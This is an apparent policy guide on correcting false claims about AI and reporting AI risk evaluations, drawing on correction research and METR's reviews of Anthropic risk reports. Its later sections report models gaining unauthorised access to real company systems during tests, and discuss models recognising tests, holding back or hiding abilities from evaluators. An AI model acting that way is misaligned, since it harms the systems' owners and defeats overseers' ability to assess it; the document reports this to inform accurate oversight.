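> Early users of the model that comes out on Tuesday are unimpressed, so you may hear that AI has hit a wall and that the bill can wait. One release can't show that progress has stopped. Developers don't always release their strongest model, and people who use it for everyday questions may not notice progress on hard ones. It is more useful to compare the new model with the best models of six months ago than with what people hoped for. Progress could slow, and we would want to know. Good evidence would be several developers' best models failing to improve for six months on independent tests that still have room for higher scores. Until we see that, we ask you not to say in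 public that progress has stopped. We'll send you the first independent results on Friday.

The promised follow-up matters at least as much as the warning, given how well tags worked when they came after the headline. It should go out even if nobody makes the predicted claim. Otherwise the minister may later remember the claim about caseworkers, forget that it came from a warning, and think the developer made it.

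## Writing and delivering a correction

Corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim without eliminating it. A widely cited meta-analysis of experiments seemed to show that they barely work for claims about science. Mistaken claims about AI often come from research papers and test results, so if that finding is right, correcting them would do little.

### Do corrections of scientific claims work?

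In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were "on average, not successful". After correcting some coding mistakes, they pooled 245 results from 75 studies and found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.26, so the true effect could be zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that the null result came from averaging two different kinds of effect. The correction effect is how much less people believe a claim after reading a correction. The persistence effect is how much more they still believe it than they did before hearing it, or than people who never heard it. Chan and Albarracín put a minus sign on the persistence effect and averaged it with the correction effect.

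Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to judging a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five succeeded on five pounds and failed on five, but nobody would average the two and say the diet did nothing.

Suppose officials rate the statement "AI can do a lawyer's job" at 30 out of 100, and at 70 after reading about an exam result. Three possible corrections would score as follows:

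| Correction | Belief afterwards | Correction effect | Persistence, with a minus sign | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 70 | 0 | −40 | −20 |
| Undoes half the damage | 50 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Works completely | 30 | +40 | 0 | +20 |

An average of zero therefore means that a correction undid about half the damage. Negative scores are also misleading. Chan and Albarracín (2025) say in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that a negative score would mean a correction backfired, but the useless correction in the table scores −20 even though it didn't raise anyone's belief.

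When Simmons separated the two effects, he estimated 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence, both clearly different from zero. Chan and Albarracín used a different statistical model and estimated the correction effect at 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. An effect of that size means that about 65% of people who haven't read a correction believe the claim more strongly than the average person who has. Chan and Albarracín also say they never suggested that corrections had no effect, so the two sides agree on the main practical point, which is that corrections do have an effect.

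Chan and Albarracín combined the effects because they mainly wanted to know which features make corrections work better, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. Combining them let the researchers use all the results. They also found signs that researchers leave results unpublished when a correction is ineffective or, in studies of persistence, when persistence is weak. The combined results looked more balanced, but opposite biases can cancel out on a graph and still distort both sets of results, so the true correction effect may be somewhat below 0.39.

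Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, re-ran the analysis and confirmed its main results. Their replication supports the arithmetic, but it can't show that most readers interpreted the average correctly.

The critics are right about the headline. Corrections of scientific claims reduce belief, but apparently by less than corrections in general. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and others reported effects of 1.14 to 1.33 for corrections in general. Simmons warns against quoting even the separate averages, because the underlying experiments differ so much. It is safer to conclude only that a correction is worth sending but will probably leave some of the belief in place.

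### Does correcting a claim backfire?

Many people who might issue a correction worry that it will backfire. For *Familiarity backfire effects?* (2026), Nibat, Trendel and colleagues surveyed 301 managers and found that 69% had heard of the possibility. Their average concern was 67 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers have described two kinds of backfire. In worldview backfire, a correction challenges something people care about, and they defend the claim so hard that they end up believing it more. *Misinformation and Its Correction* traces the alarm about this to experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. In familiarity backfire, the correction repeats the claim, and people later remember the claim but not that it was false. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) found only one clear demonstration of this, in an unpublished manuscript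 about a leaflet on flu vaccine myths.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find familiarity backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated a 2017 experiment that had reported it. The researchers added a leaflet that listed only the myths, labelled as myths, which should be especially likely to backfire because it gives readers little else to remember. They still did not reproduce the effect. Nibat and colleagues ran five studies with 4,337 people, using false stories about companies. Repeating a story made people believe it more, but never by more than the correction reduced their belief.

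Nibat and colleagues list several earlier experiments that did report backfire, and think it is more likely when a correction is very brief. Distrust of the source may also matter. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports three experiments with 1,156 people, some of whom read a correction of a claim they had never seen. This did no harm immediately or after a week. But when readers had reason to distrust the source, some reasoned that if "they" denied that a sports arena had caused a government deficit, it probably had. This reasoning appeared in open-ended answers but not in rating scales, so the effect may partly depend on how the researchers measured belief.

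Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* concludes that the risk of worldview backfire is not a good enough reason to avoid correcting people, and that still seems right. However, all this evidence comes from members of the public, and a minister who has based a programme on a claim has more to defend than they did.

### How quickly the effect fades

Corrections fade more often than they backfire. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested a real fact-check on 1,841 people during the 2017 British general election. It concerned the claim that migrants from the EU had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. The fact-check showed that immigration did add to costs, but that new technology and better standards of care had added ten times as much, and inflation and wages eighteen times as much.

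Right after reading the fact-check, people were 0.19 to 0.30 points closer to disbelief on a five-point scale than a control group. When the researchers asked again an average of 16 days later, the difference was gone. The claim was prominent in the campaign, so many participants could have heard it again in the meantime.

American results are a little better. A 2023 article by Coppock and colleagues reported eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 election. It estimated that 66% of a fact-check's initial effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers those estimates to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the second from zero.

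The researchers followed six fact-checks for more than two weeks. Only one still had a clear effect, which had barely faded, and it isn't clear why. A correction that reaches a minister in January may therefore have little effect on a decision in March unless somebody sends it again.

### Eight choices

Each heading below shows whether the evidence comes from policymakers or only from the public. "Untested" means that no study cited here tested the choice.

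#### Whether to correct at all: tested on policymakers

The best evidence that correcting policymakers helps is *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 534 state legislators. Some were asked to estimate how much the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average guess was 48, while the true figure was 26.

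Some of this group then saw the true figure. Their own support for such practices averaged 7.8, compared with 11.3 among those who had guessed without seeing it. Seeing the figure also slightly reduced their dislike of the other party, though this result was borderline. It had no clear effect on their support for political violence.

This is encouraging, but only 7.8% of invited legislators took part, and they answered right after the correction. They were also correcting their own guesses, which is probably easier than giving up a claim they have made in a speech.

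Any mistaken claim that somebody may rely on in a decision is worth correcting. The main drawback is that corrections take up policymakers' attention. Few of the legislators whom Kalla and Porter contacted opened the data they were offered, so an office that gets weekly corrections about trivial claims may stop reading any of them.

#### Whether to repeat the claim: tested only on the public

The correction should repeat the claim once, in the words people will remember. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, a correction that referred directly to the false detail reduced later references to it by 1.9 on average. A correction that referred to it only vaguely and offered no alternative worked no better than no correction. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) found that reminding people of the false claim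 helped them remember the correction and revise their beliefs.

MIT's notice fails this test. It names the paper but doesn't mention any of its findings, so someone who remembers only "44% more materials" would have no reason to connect the notice with that figure.

#### How much detail to give: tested only on the public

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) found in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* that a correction's layout matters little if it contains the key elements. Clear wording matters more. In the company experiments, a label saying that fact-checkers had found a story "false" worked better than one saying that they "disputed" it. That doesn't justify calling a claim false when it is only unsupported, but "withdrawn" is as clear as "false" and may be more accurate.

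Explaining how a mistake came about seems to add little to a correction. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told some participants that the false information was an honest error and others that it was a deliberate deception. Neither explanation worked better than a plain correction.

So MIT's silence about what went wrong may have mattered less than it seems. Readers mainly need to know why they can't use the evidence, and "MIT has no confidence in the data" explains that. Further detail can go in an attachment for officials who want it.

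#### Whether to supply an alternative explanation: tested only on the public

An alternative explanation helps because it fills the gap left when a false claim is corrected. In the experiment on vague corrections, adding one reduced references to the false detail by about 2.5, even when the correction was otherwise vague. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports that alternative explanations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories, though only modestly. But the effect of the British fact-check on immigration disappeared even though it also offered an alternative.

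When the false claim is a number, the natural replacement is a more accurate number. Druckman and colleagues gave legislators one, but no group learned only that its guess was wrong, so the experiment can't show how much the number itself helped.

When no better number exists, the correction should say so. Otherwise the office may look for another source for the old figure, as the European Commission's spokesperson did. A figure from a study of a different job or industry would be a poor substitute because it would lead to another mistaken claim.

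#### Whether to address the wider conclusion: untested

Other studies support Van Huijstee's finding that corrections change beliefs more than attitudes. According to the errata, fact-checks changed factual beliefs about thirteen times as much as attitudes toward the people and institutions concerned. Nibat and colleagues similarly found that corrections only partly restored people's opinion of a company. However, the American legislators changed a related attitude without prompting, perhaps because it depended directly on what they thought the other side would do.

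It therefore makes sense to add a sentence naming the conclusion at risk. The errata are a good model. They quote each mistaken sentence, give the corrected version beneath it, and state that one of the article's conclusions changes but the finding about the first week still stands.

#### Who should deliver it: tested on policymakers, but with advice

In one experiment, local policymakers adopted a recommended policy more often when the sender shared their ideology, but the experiment didn't involve a correction. The evidence on corrections comes from the public. Horvath and colleagues attributed the same fact-check to an independent organisation, the left-leaning Guardian or the right-leaning Telegraph. The source made little difference overall, but people who had voted to leave the EU tended to resist the correction when it came from The Guardian and accept it when it came from either of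 the other two.

Quaranta and Arrigoni (2025) found in *Politicians' misinformation, its correction, and partisanship in Italy* that corrections from official, academic and fact-checking sources generally worked, though people who liked the politician who made the false statement resisted them more. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits and More Effective When Labelled as a Fact-Check* found that people believed a correction more when the corrector seemed expert and honest.

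The best messenger is probably an expert whom the office already trusts and who has nothing to gain from the correction. An AI company is a poor choice for telling a sceptical minister that AI can do more than she thinks. A researcher known for criticising AI companies could be a very good choice, since the minister would have little reason to suspect a sales pitch.

#### Whether to do it privately or publicly: comparison untested

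The best evidence for public pressure is weaker than it first appears. In Nyhan and Reifler's experiment, somebody publicly questioned the accuracy of 5 of the legislators who had received warning letters (1.3%) and 22 of the others (2.8%). The researchers tested only for an improvement. The result would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance if they had also allowed for the possibility that the letters made things worse. The letters also didn't correct any particular claim.

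The warned legislators don't seem to have spoken less, judging by their press coverage and websites. Nyhan and Reifler couldn't tell whether the legislators had made fewer specific claims, as the fact-checked Italian politicians did.

Contacting a minister privately gives them the chance to drop a claim before defending it. A private message doesn't reach people who heard the speech, so it should also ask the minister's office to change the published text and suggest a date. If the office refuses, a public correction can still stop other people from repeating the claim.

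#### When to repeat the correction: tested only on the public

*One Dose Is Not Enough* tested the World Health Organization's graphics correcting myths about COVID-19. The benefit of one correction was short-lived if people soon saw the same myth again. A second correction didn't improve their beliefs further, but it preserved the gain from the first.

So the sender should repeat a correction when the claim comes back, and again shortly before any decision that depends on it. A reminder after a week or two also seems reasonable, because much of the effect had gone by then in the American experiments. With AI, the sender should check each time that the correction is still true.

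### Rewriting MIT's notice

MIT wrote its notice to correct the research record, and a minister's office needs different things from it. This version has 120 words below the heading:

> **Withdrawn figures on AI and materials research (5 December 2026)**
>
> Please stop using the figures "44% more materials" and "39% more patents" for the effect of AI on research. Both come from a 2024 paper by an MIT student. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data, but privacy rules prevent it from saying why. Machine learning has clearly helped materials research in some cases, but we know of no reliable estimate of the overall gain, so we can't offer a replacement figure. Any plan that assumes gains of this size, or that the best scientists gain most, needs other evidence. You could say, "AI is helping some materials scientists, but we can't yet put a number on it."

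The note begins with the request because some readers won't read any further. It explains MIT's silence so that the office doesn't mistake it for doubt about the withdrawal.

The sentence about machine learning rests on the judgement of one researcher, Johannes Margraf of Bayreuth, so adding a concrete example would make it more convincing. The sentence about a replacement figure needs to be checked with a quick search before the note goes out, since somebody could publish a sound estimate at any time. A speechwriter can use the suggested wording in place of the old number.

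### Correcting a claim that was too low

The same form works for the claim that AI progress stalled when GPT-5 came out. This note also has 120 words below the heading:

> **AI progress did not stall in 2025 (5 December 2026)**
>
> We ask that you no longer say AI progress stalled in 2025. The idea comes from disappointment with GPT-5, released that August. Many users had already seen much of the improvement in earlier models. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that GPT-5 completed half of tasks that take professionals about 135 minutes, up from about 90 minutes for OpenAI's April model. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of a conjecture open since 2002. Progress could still slow, but any plan that assumes it already has, such as leaving regulation until the 2030s, needs other evidence. The METR figures describe 2025 models, so we would like to give you newer ones before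 you quote any. You could say, "AI kept improving after GPT-5, and our plans should allow for more."

The note gives an alternative explanation early because, without one, a reader who remembers the complaints about GPT-5 might think that METR had missed something. The note also includes replacement figures, but they go out of date quickly, and a minister who quoted them without a year would soon be understating AI again.

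Each note covers one claim and what remains uncertain about it. Neither is meant to make the office more sceptical or more enthusiastic about AI in general.

### How corrections fail

Most failed corrections leave some sign in what the office says or writes next. These signs follow from the evidence above and the cases in earlier sections, but nobody has tested them as a checklist.

| Failure | How it shows |
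|---|---|
| Nobody read the correction | The office is surprised when someone mentions it |
| It was too vague | Staff know that "some study" had problems, but can't say which figure to drop |
| It left a gap | The office looks for a new source for the same number |
| The wording was too cautious | Staff say that experts disagree about the claim |
| The wider conclusion survived | The number has gone, but the recommendation hasn't changed |
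| The messenger was wrong | The reply is about the sender's motives and doesn't mention the evidence |
| The effect faded | The claim returns weeks later, and staff remember the correction only when prompted |
| Publicity made the office defensive | Its statements become too vague to check |
| The correction became outdated | Staff use it to dismiss what newer systems can do |
| It went too far | Staff conclude that AI is useless, or that it can do anything |

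## Reporting risk evaluations so that the findings are remembered correctly

Policymakers can form a mistaken belief from a sound finding, even when it was reported accurately. For example, evaluators may write that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability, and a year later an official may remember that AI doesn't have it. Or a model may do something alarming in a test, and the official may remember that it does this in ordinary use. More careful reporting at the start might prevent both mistakes, so that no one has to correct them later.

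A risk evaluation tests or reviews whether an AI system could cause or help cause serious harm. Its result usually reaches a minister through a developer's report, a summary, press coverage and a briefing. Nobody seems to have studied where an AI evaluation's qualifications are lost along this route, but health research offers a parallel. "The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases" (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. Of the releases about animal research, 36% exaggerated what it meant for humans. When the release did this, 86% of news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't.

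Applying animal results to people is a lot like applying test results to the real world. The study was observational, so journalists may have made the same exaggerations anyway. Still, whoever writes the first summary of an evaluation is probably in the best position to keep later reports of the finding accurate.

### From test score to real-world risk

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), suggests that policymakers ask exactly what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

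How well a test result supports a claim depends partly on whether the claim concerns a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, or an abstract construct, such as intelligence. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

To judge whether the evidence supports the claim, the brief uses five kinds of validity:

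- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with an established measure?
- Construct validity: does it measure the intended ability, or something else, such as skill at taking tests?
- External validity: would the result hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people interpret the result and act on it?

The brief's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are so hard that experts with doctorates get only 65% right. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The claim that it can answer specialised questions across science needs more evidence, such as results in medicine and engineering, and on questions that don't list possible answers. The score gives little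 support to the claim that the model can reason like a graduate about anything, because GPQA doesn't test reasoning outside science or show that its scores correlate with other measures of reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues concentrate on companies that overstate what their models can do, though they say that the same framework can test claims about risk. They also warn that poor tests could create a "false sense of security" about unsafe systems. Applied to risk evaluations, the framework has to work in both directions:

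| Step | Why the claim may be too high | Why the claim may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Test to score | The model saw the questions in training | A technical fault or a tight time limit stopped the model |
| Score to capability | The test covers only a small part of the work | The tester used poor prompts or tools, or the model recognised the test and held back |
| Capability to real-world risk | Users would also need materials or skills that AI doesn't provide | Users can try far more often than the tester did, or find gaps in the safeguards |

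ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual models' figures are less certain, because METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person, and people vary. If those estimates were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, a model's result could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The true figure for GPT-5, which METR puts at 135 minutes, could then be anywhere from about one hour to just over five. A minister can therefore more safely quote the trend than any one model's figure.

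A newer difficulty is that the strongest models pass most of the tests. Before the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on what it could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and said it would need more time and more tests to be more confident.

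In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as "very low". Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, so the rating depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported the rating, but accepted the rating after seeing later evidence (METR, 2026). A minister who hears "very low" would probably assume the rating came from a test that the model had failed.

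### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a tester gives a model 20 independent attempts at a task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest success rate that would still produce 20 failures at least 5% of the time comes from setting this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

Statisticians call 13.9% the one-sided 95% upper bound. With 100 attempts, the same calculation gives 3.0%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the bound.

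| Result | Highest compatible success rate | What the minister could read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | "The model failed all 20 attempts. A model that succeeds about one time in seven could still do that, so we can't tell you that it is unable to do this." |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | "The model failed all 100 attempts. It is unlikely to succeed more than 3 times in 100 under the conditions we tested, but the true figure may not be zero." |

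Readers can easily mistake the 13.9% bound for the chance that the model has the ability, or for a best guess at the success rate, which may well be zero. Getting the bound down to 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

Whether a 3% success rate is reassuring depends on how many times someone could try. A person who can make 50 independent attempts for free has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt is expensive or likely to alert the police, the same 3% is much less worrying.

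The calculation also accounts only for chance. A hundred failures at one task are weak evidence about a different task. If the tester used poor prompts or left out a tool that a real user would have, the 3% figure applies only to that weak set-up. A report should therefore describe how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, a process evaluators call elicitation.

Searches for past incidents have the same weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. That search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Someone who read the July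 announcement and said "three incidents" in September would have been wrong, although it accurately described what Anthropic had found by then.

METR (2026) worded a similar result carefully in August. After an "initial scan" of its own evaluations, it said it "currently" had no evidence that AI agents had hacked anyone during them, and it promised a more detailed update. The words "initial" and "currently" show that the answer might change, but they are easy to cut from a summary, so it would help to add the date and the number of records searched.

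### What it means to find something

One success is about as easy to misread as none. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.13% (one in 800) to 24.9% (one in four), using a two-sided 95% interval. "It did this in a test" shows that the model can do it at least sometimes, but not how often or whether it would happen outside the test.

In the four incidents at Anthropic, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an evaluation partner's set-up had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into released versions. "Claude breaks into companies" would therefore be a poor description of ordinary use, but "It was only a test" would also be misleading, because the systems the models got into were real.

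Anthropic seems to have erred on the reassuring side. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. Anyone in Congress who read the letter but missed the later change may still remember only the first explanation.

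A sentence more likely to be remembered correctly would have been, "Our models broke into real systems during tests in which they had been told there was no internet connection, and we don't yet know what this implies about their behaviour elsewhere."

### METR's review of a "low" risk

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from the models it had on 15 July. The report concluded, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

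Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on eight main claims, several of them hedged. For example, Anthropic thinks its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities. If a model did have a severe, widespread problem that nobody had noticed, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger, or they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

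METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

They were much more critical of the evidence. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

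Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR says that during Anthropic's check it changed some wording and a point of method, but none of its conclusions.

If a briefing says only that METR agreed the risk was low, the minister loses most of this:

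| What "low risk" leaves out | What the minister might wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| The verdict covers models that existed on 15 July 2026 | It covers whatever Anthropic is selling now |
| It concerns catastrophic harm from misalignment | It also covers criminals who misuse the models |
| The main reason is limited capability | The safeguards work |
| It is a best guess from evidence that METR found inadequate | A test has ruled the danger out |
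| Anthropic's previous rating was "very low" | Things are stable or improving |

Forgetting why a risk was rated low does the most damage. A low rating based on safeguards might well still hold when a stronger model arrives, but one based on the model's limited capability has to be reassessed, because the stronger model removes the reason for it. An official who remembers the rating but not the reason would not know to ask for a reassessment.

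Readers can also easily miss whether a risk rating has risen or fallen. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide for cybersecurity readers, notes that the August rating of "low" was higher than the earlier "very low". A rating of "low" sounds like good news to readers who never saw the earlier ones.

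Quoting only METR's criticisms would mislead the minister in the other direction. "Far from adequate" describes Anthropic's evidence, and a minister who heard nothing else might think METR had found the models dangerous. A short note can include both the verdict and the criticism:

> **Anthropic's July 2026 models and the risk of catastrophe**
>
> METR, an outside evaluator, thinks Anthropic is probably right that its July 2026 models carried a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's previous rating was "very low". METR's main reason is that the models weren't capable enough, so the verdict may not hold for stronger ones. It also thinks Anthropic's evidence is too weak to confidently rule out the danger. It would be wrong to describe this as a finding that Anthropic's AI is safe. We will check the verdict again by 15 January 2027, or sooner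 if Anthropic or METR changes its view.

The release of a clearly more capable model should prompt an earlier revision, and Anthropic has already released Opus 5 since the cut-off date. A serious monitoring failure should also prompt one, as should evidence that models hid abilities from testers or behaved better when they recognised a test. A review by people with better access to the company could also change the verdict.

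Independent evaluators are already getting better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The next month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automating research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

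That review concerns a different route to disaster, so it doesn't overturn the October verdict. But it is a reason to re-examine that verdict, because the verdict depended on the same models having limited capabilities.

Outsiders can check only some of this. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but a briefing should still mention the redactions so that the minister knows she is relying partly on METR's judgement.

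### How a finding about biological weapons went out of date

In January 2024, two studies reported that language models gave little measurable help to people planning a biological attack. One was "The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks" by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Teams playing the attackers drew up plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The study found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans.

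OpenAI's study, "Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation", tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage.

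Neither study showed that AI doesn't help with bioweapons, though an official could easily have remembered the results that way. Both studies were small enough to miss a modest effect, and both tested 2023 models on planning and information, not on laboratory work. OpenAI also said that future systems might give much more help.

In September 2024 OpenAI rated its new model o1 a "medium" risk in this area, after rating GPT-4o "low" a few months earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio (2026), described this as a pattern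 across several companies.

"We can't rule it out" is a weaker claim than "it helps a lot", and the best laboratory evidence from that period was mixed. "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be chance. A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. So although those models did very well on written biology tests, it was still uncertain whether that capability translated into real-world risk.

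In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much extra help AI gives, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He was defending his company's record and gave no figures, but his statement still conflicts with the idea that models offer little help.

A risk assessment can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded its own February safety verdict. The new rating for known biological and chemical weapons was still no worse than "low". Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating instead, so an official who relied on the headlines could have missed the change.

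As of December 2026, the claim that "studies show that AI gives little help with biological attacks" is outdated. It was reasonable about GPT-4 in early 2024, but it now understates what developers themselves think possible. The claim that "AI lets anyone make a bioweapon" would be overstated, because it leaves out both the safeguards and the difficulty of laboratory work. If the two 2024 studies had carried a label such as "2023 models only, check again when a stronger model comes out", an official would have had a reason to look again by September 2024.

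### A reporting template

Evaluators already provide some of this information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with the exact dates it covers and a statement about redactions. Under STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should describe how they drew out the model's abilities and what they compared the results with. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to state, before anyone deploys a system in a critical area such as healthcare, which claims a test is meant to support and why it is good evidence for them.

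These standards mostly serve specialists. The template below is for the page that a minister's office keeps. Its middle column contains an invented example.

| Element | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System and date tested | Model Q without its usual safeguards, 2–13 November 2026 | Reasoned proposal |
| What the test measured | Breaking into one simulated company network without human help | Reasoned proposal, based on the HAI framework |
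| Number of attempts | 100, with no successes | Some experimental support |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Two specialists spent two weeks improving the prompts and tools | Reasoned proposal |
| What the result rules out | A success rate above 3% on this network is unlikely. Success on other networks is still possible | Some experimental support for giving the number as well as the words |
| Expiry date | 13 May 2027 | Reasoned proposal |
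| Events that would change it | A stronger model, better tools, a real attack of this kind, or signs that the model held back | Reasoned proposal |

There is modest evidence for stating the number of attempts. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, online workers judged studies a little better when they saw sample sizes than when they saw confidence intervals.

The evidence is better for putting numbers next to words such as "unlikely". Budescu and colleagues (2014), in "The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world", asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports on climate change. People tended to read the words as closer to fifty-fifty than the scientists intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also gave the numerical range. The study measured understanding, but not what people remembered months later. Nobody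 seems to have tested the whole template on policymakers, or whether an expiry date makes anyone check a finding again.

An expiry date can be based on how soon models might reach a worrying level. Suppose a model can complete two-hour tasks about half the time, and officials would start to worry at 16 hours, which is three doublings away. METR originally estimated that task length doubles about every seven months, so the finding would hold for about 21 months. But if the two-hour estimate is too low by a factor of 2.3, only 1.8 doublings remain, which would take about 12 and a half months. If task length also doubles every four months instead of seven, they would take about seven months. A six-month expiry date would be cautious enough in all three cases.

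The date shouldn't be the only trigger for revisiting a verdict, because a much stronger model could appear the following week. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic defined in advance which future models its verdict would also cover. This can keep a verdict from lapsing with every minor release, if someone checks that each new model fits the definition. METR (2026) has since argued that assessing a company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing each model when it is released, partly because companies use powerful models internally before releasing them.

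### The case against more detail

The most obvious objection is length. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, according to the blogger's guide, and few ministers have time to read that much. Most American legislators in Kalla and Porter's experiments never opened the data they were offered, so a seven-line table on every evaluation might just give an office more to ignore. People could also stop reading qualifications that are always there, as they do with the small print on a medicine packet.

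Too much caution can also mislead. Staff who see "this doesn't rule out" on every page might conclude that evaluations never show anything, or that experts can't agree. Someone could also mistake an expired finding for a false one, when it just hasn't been checked recently and may still be the best evidence available. And some details shouldn't be public, because they could help an attacker.

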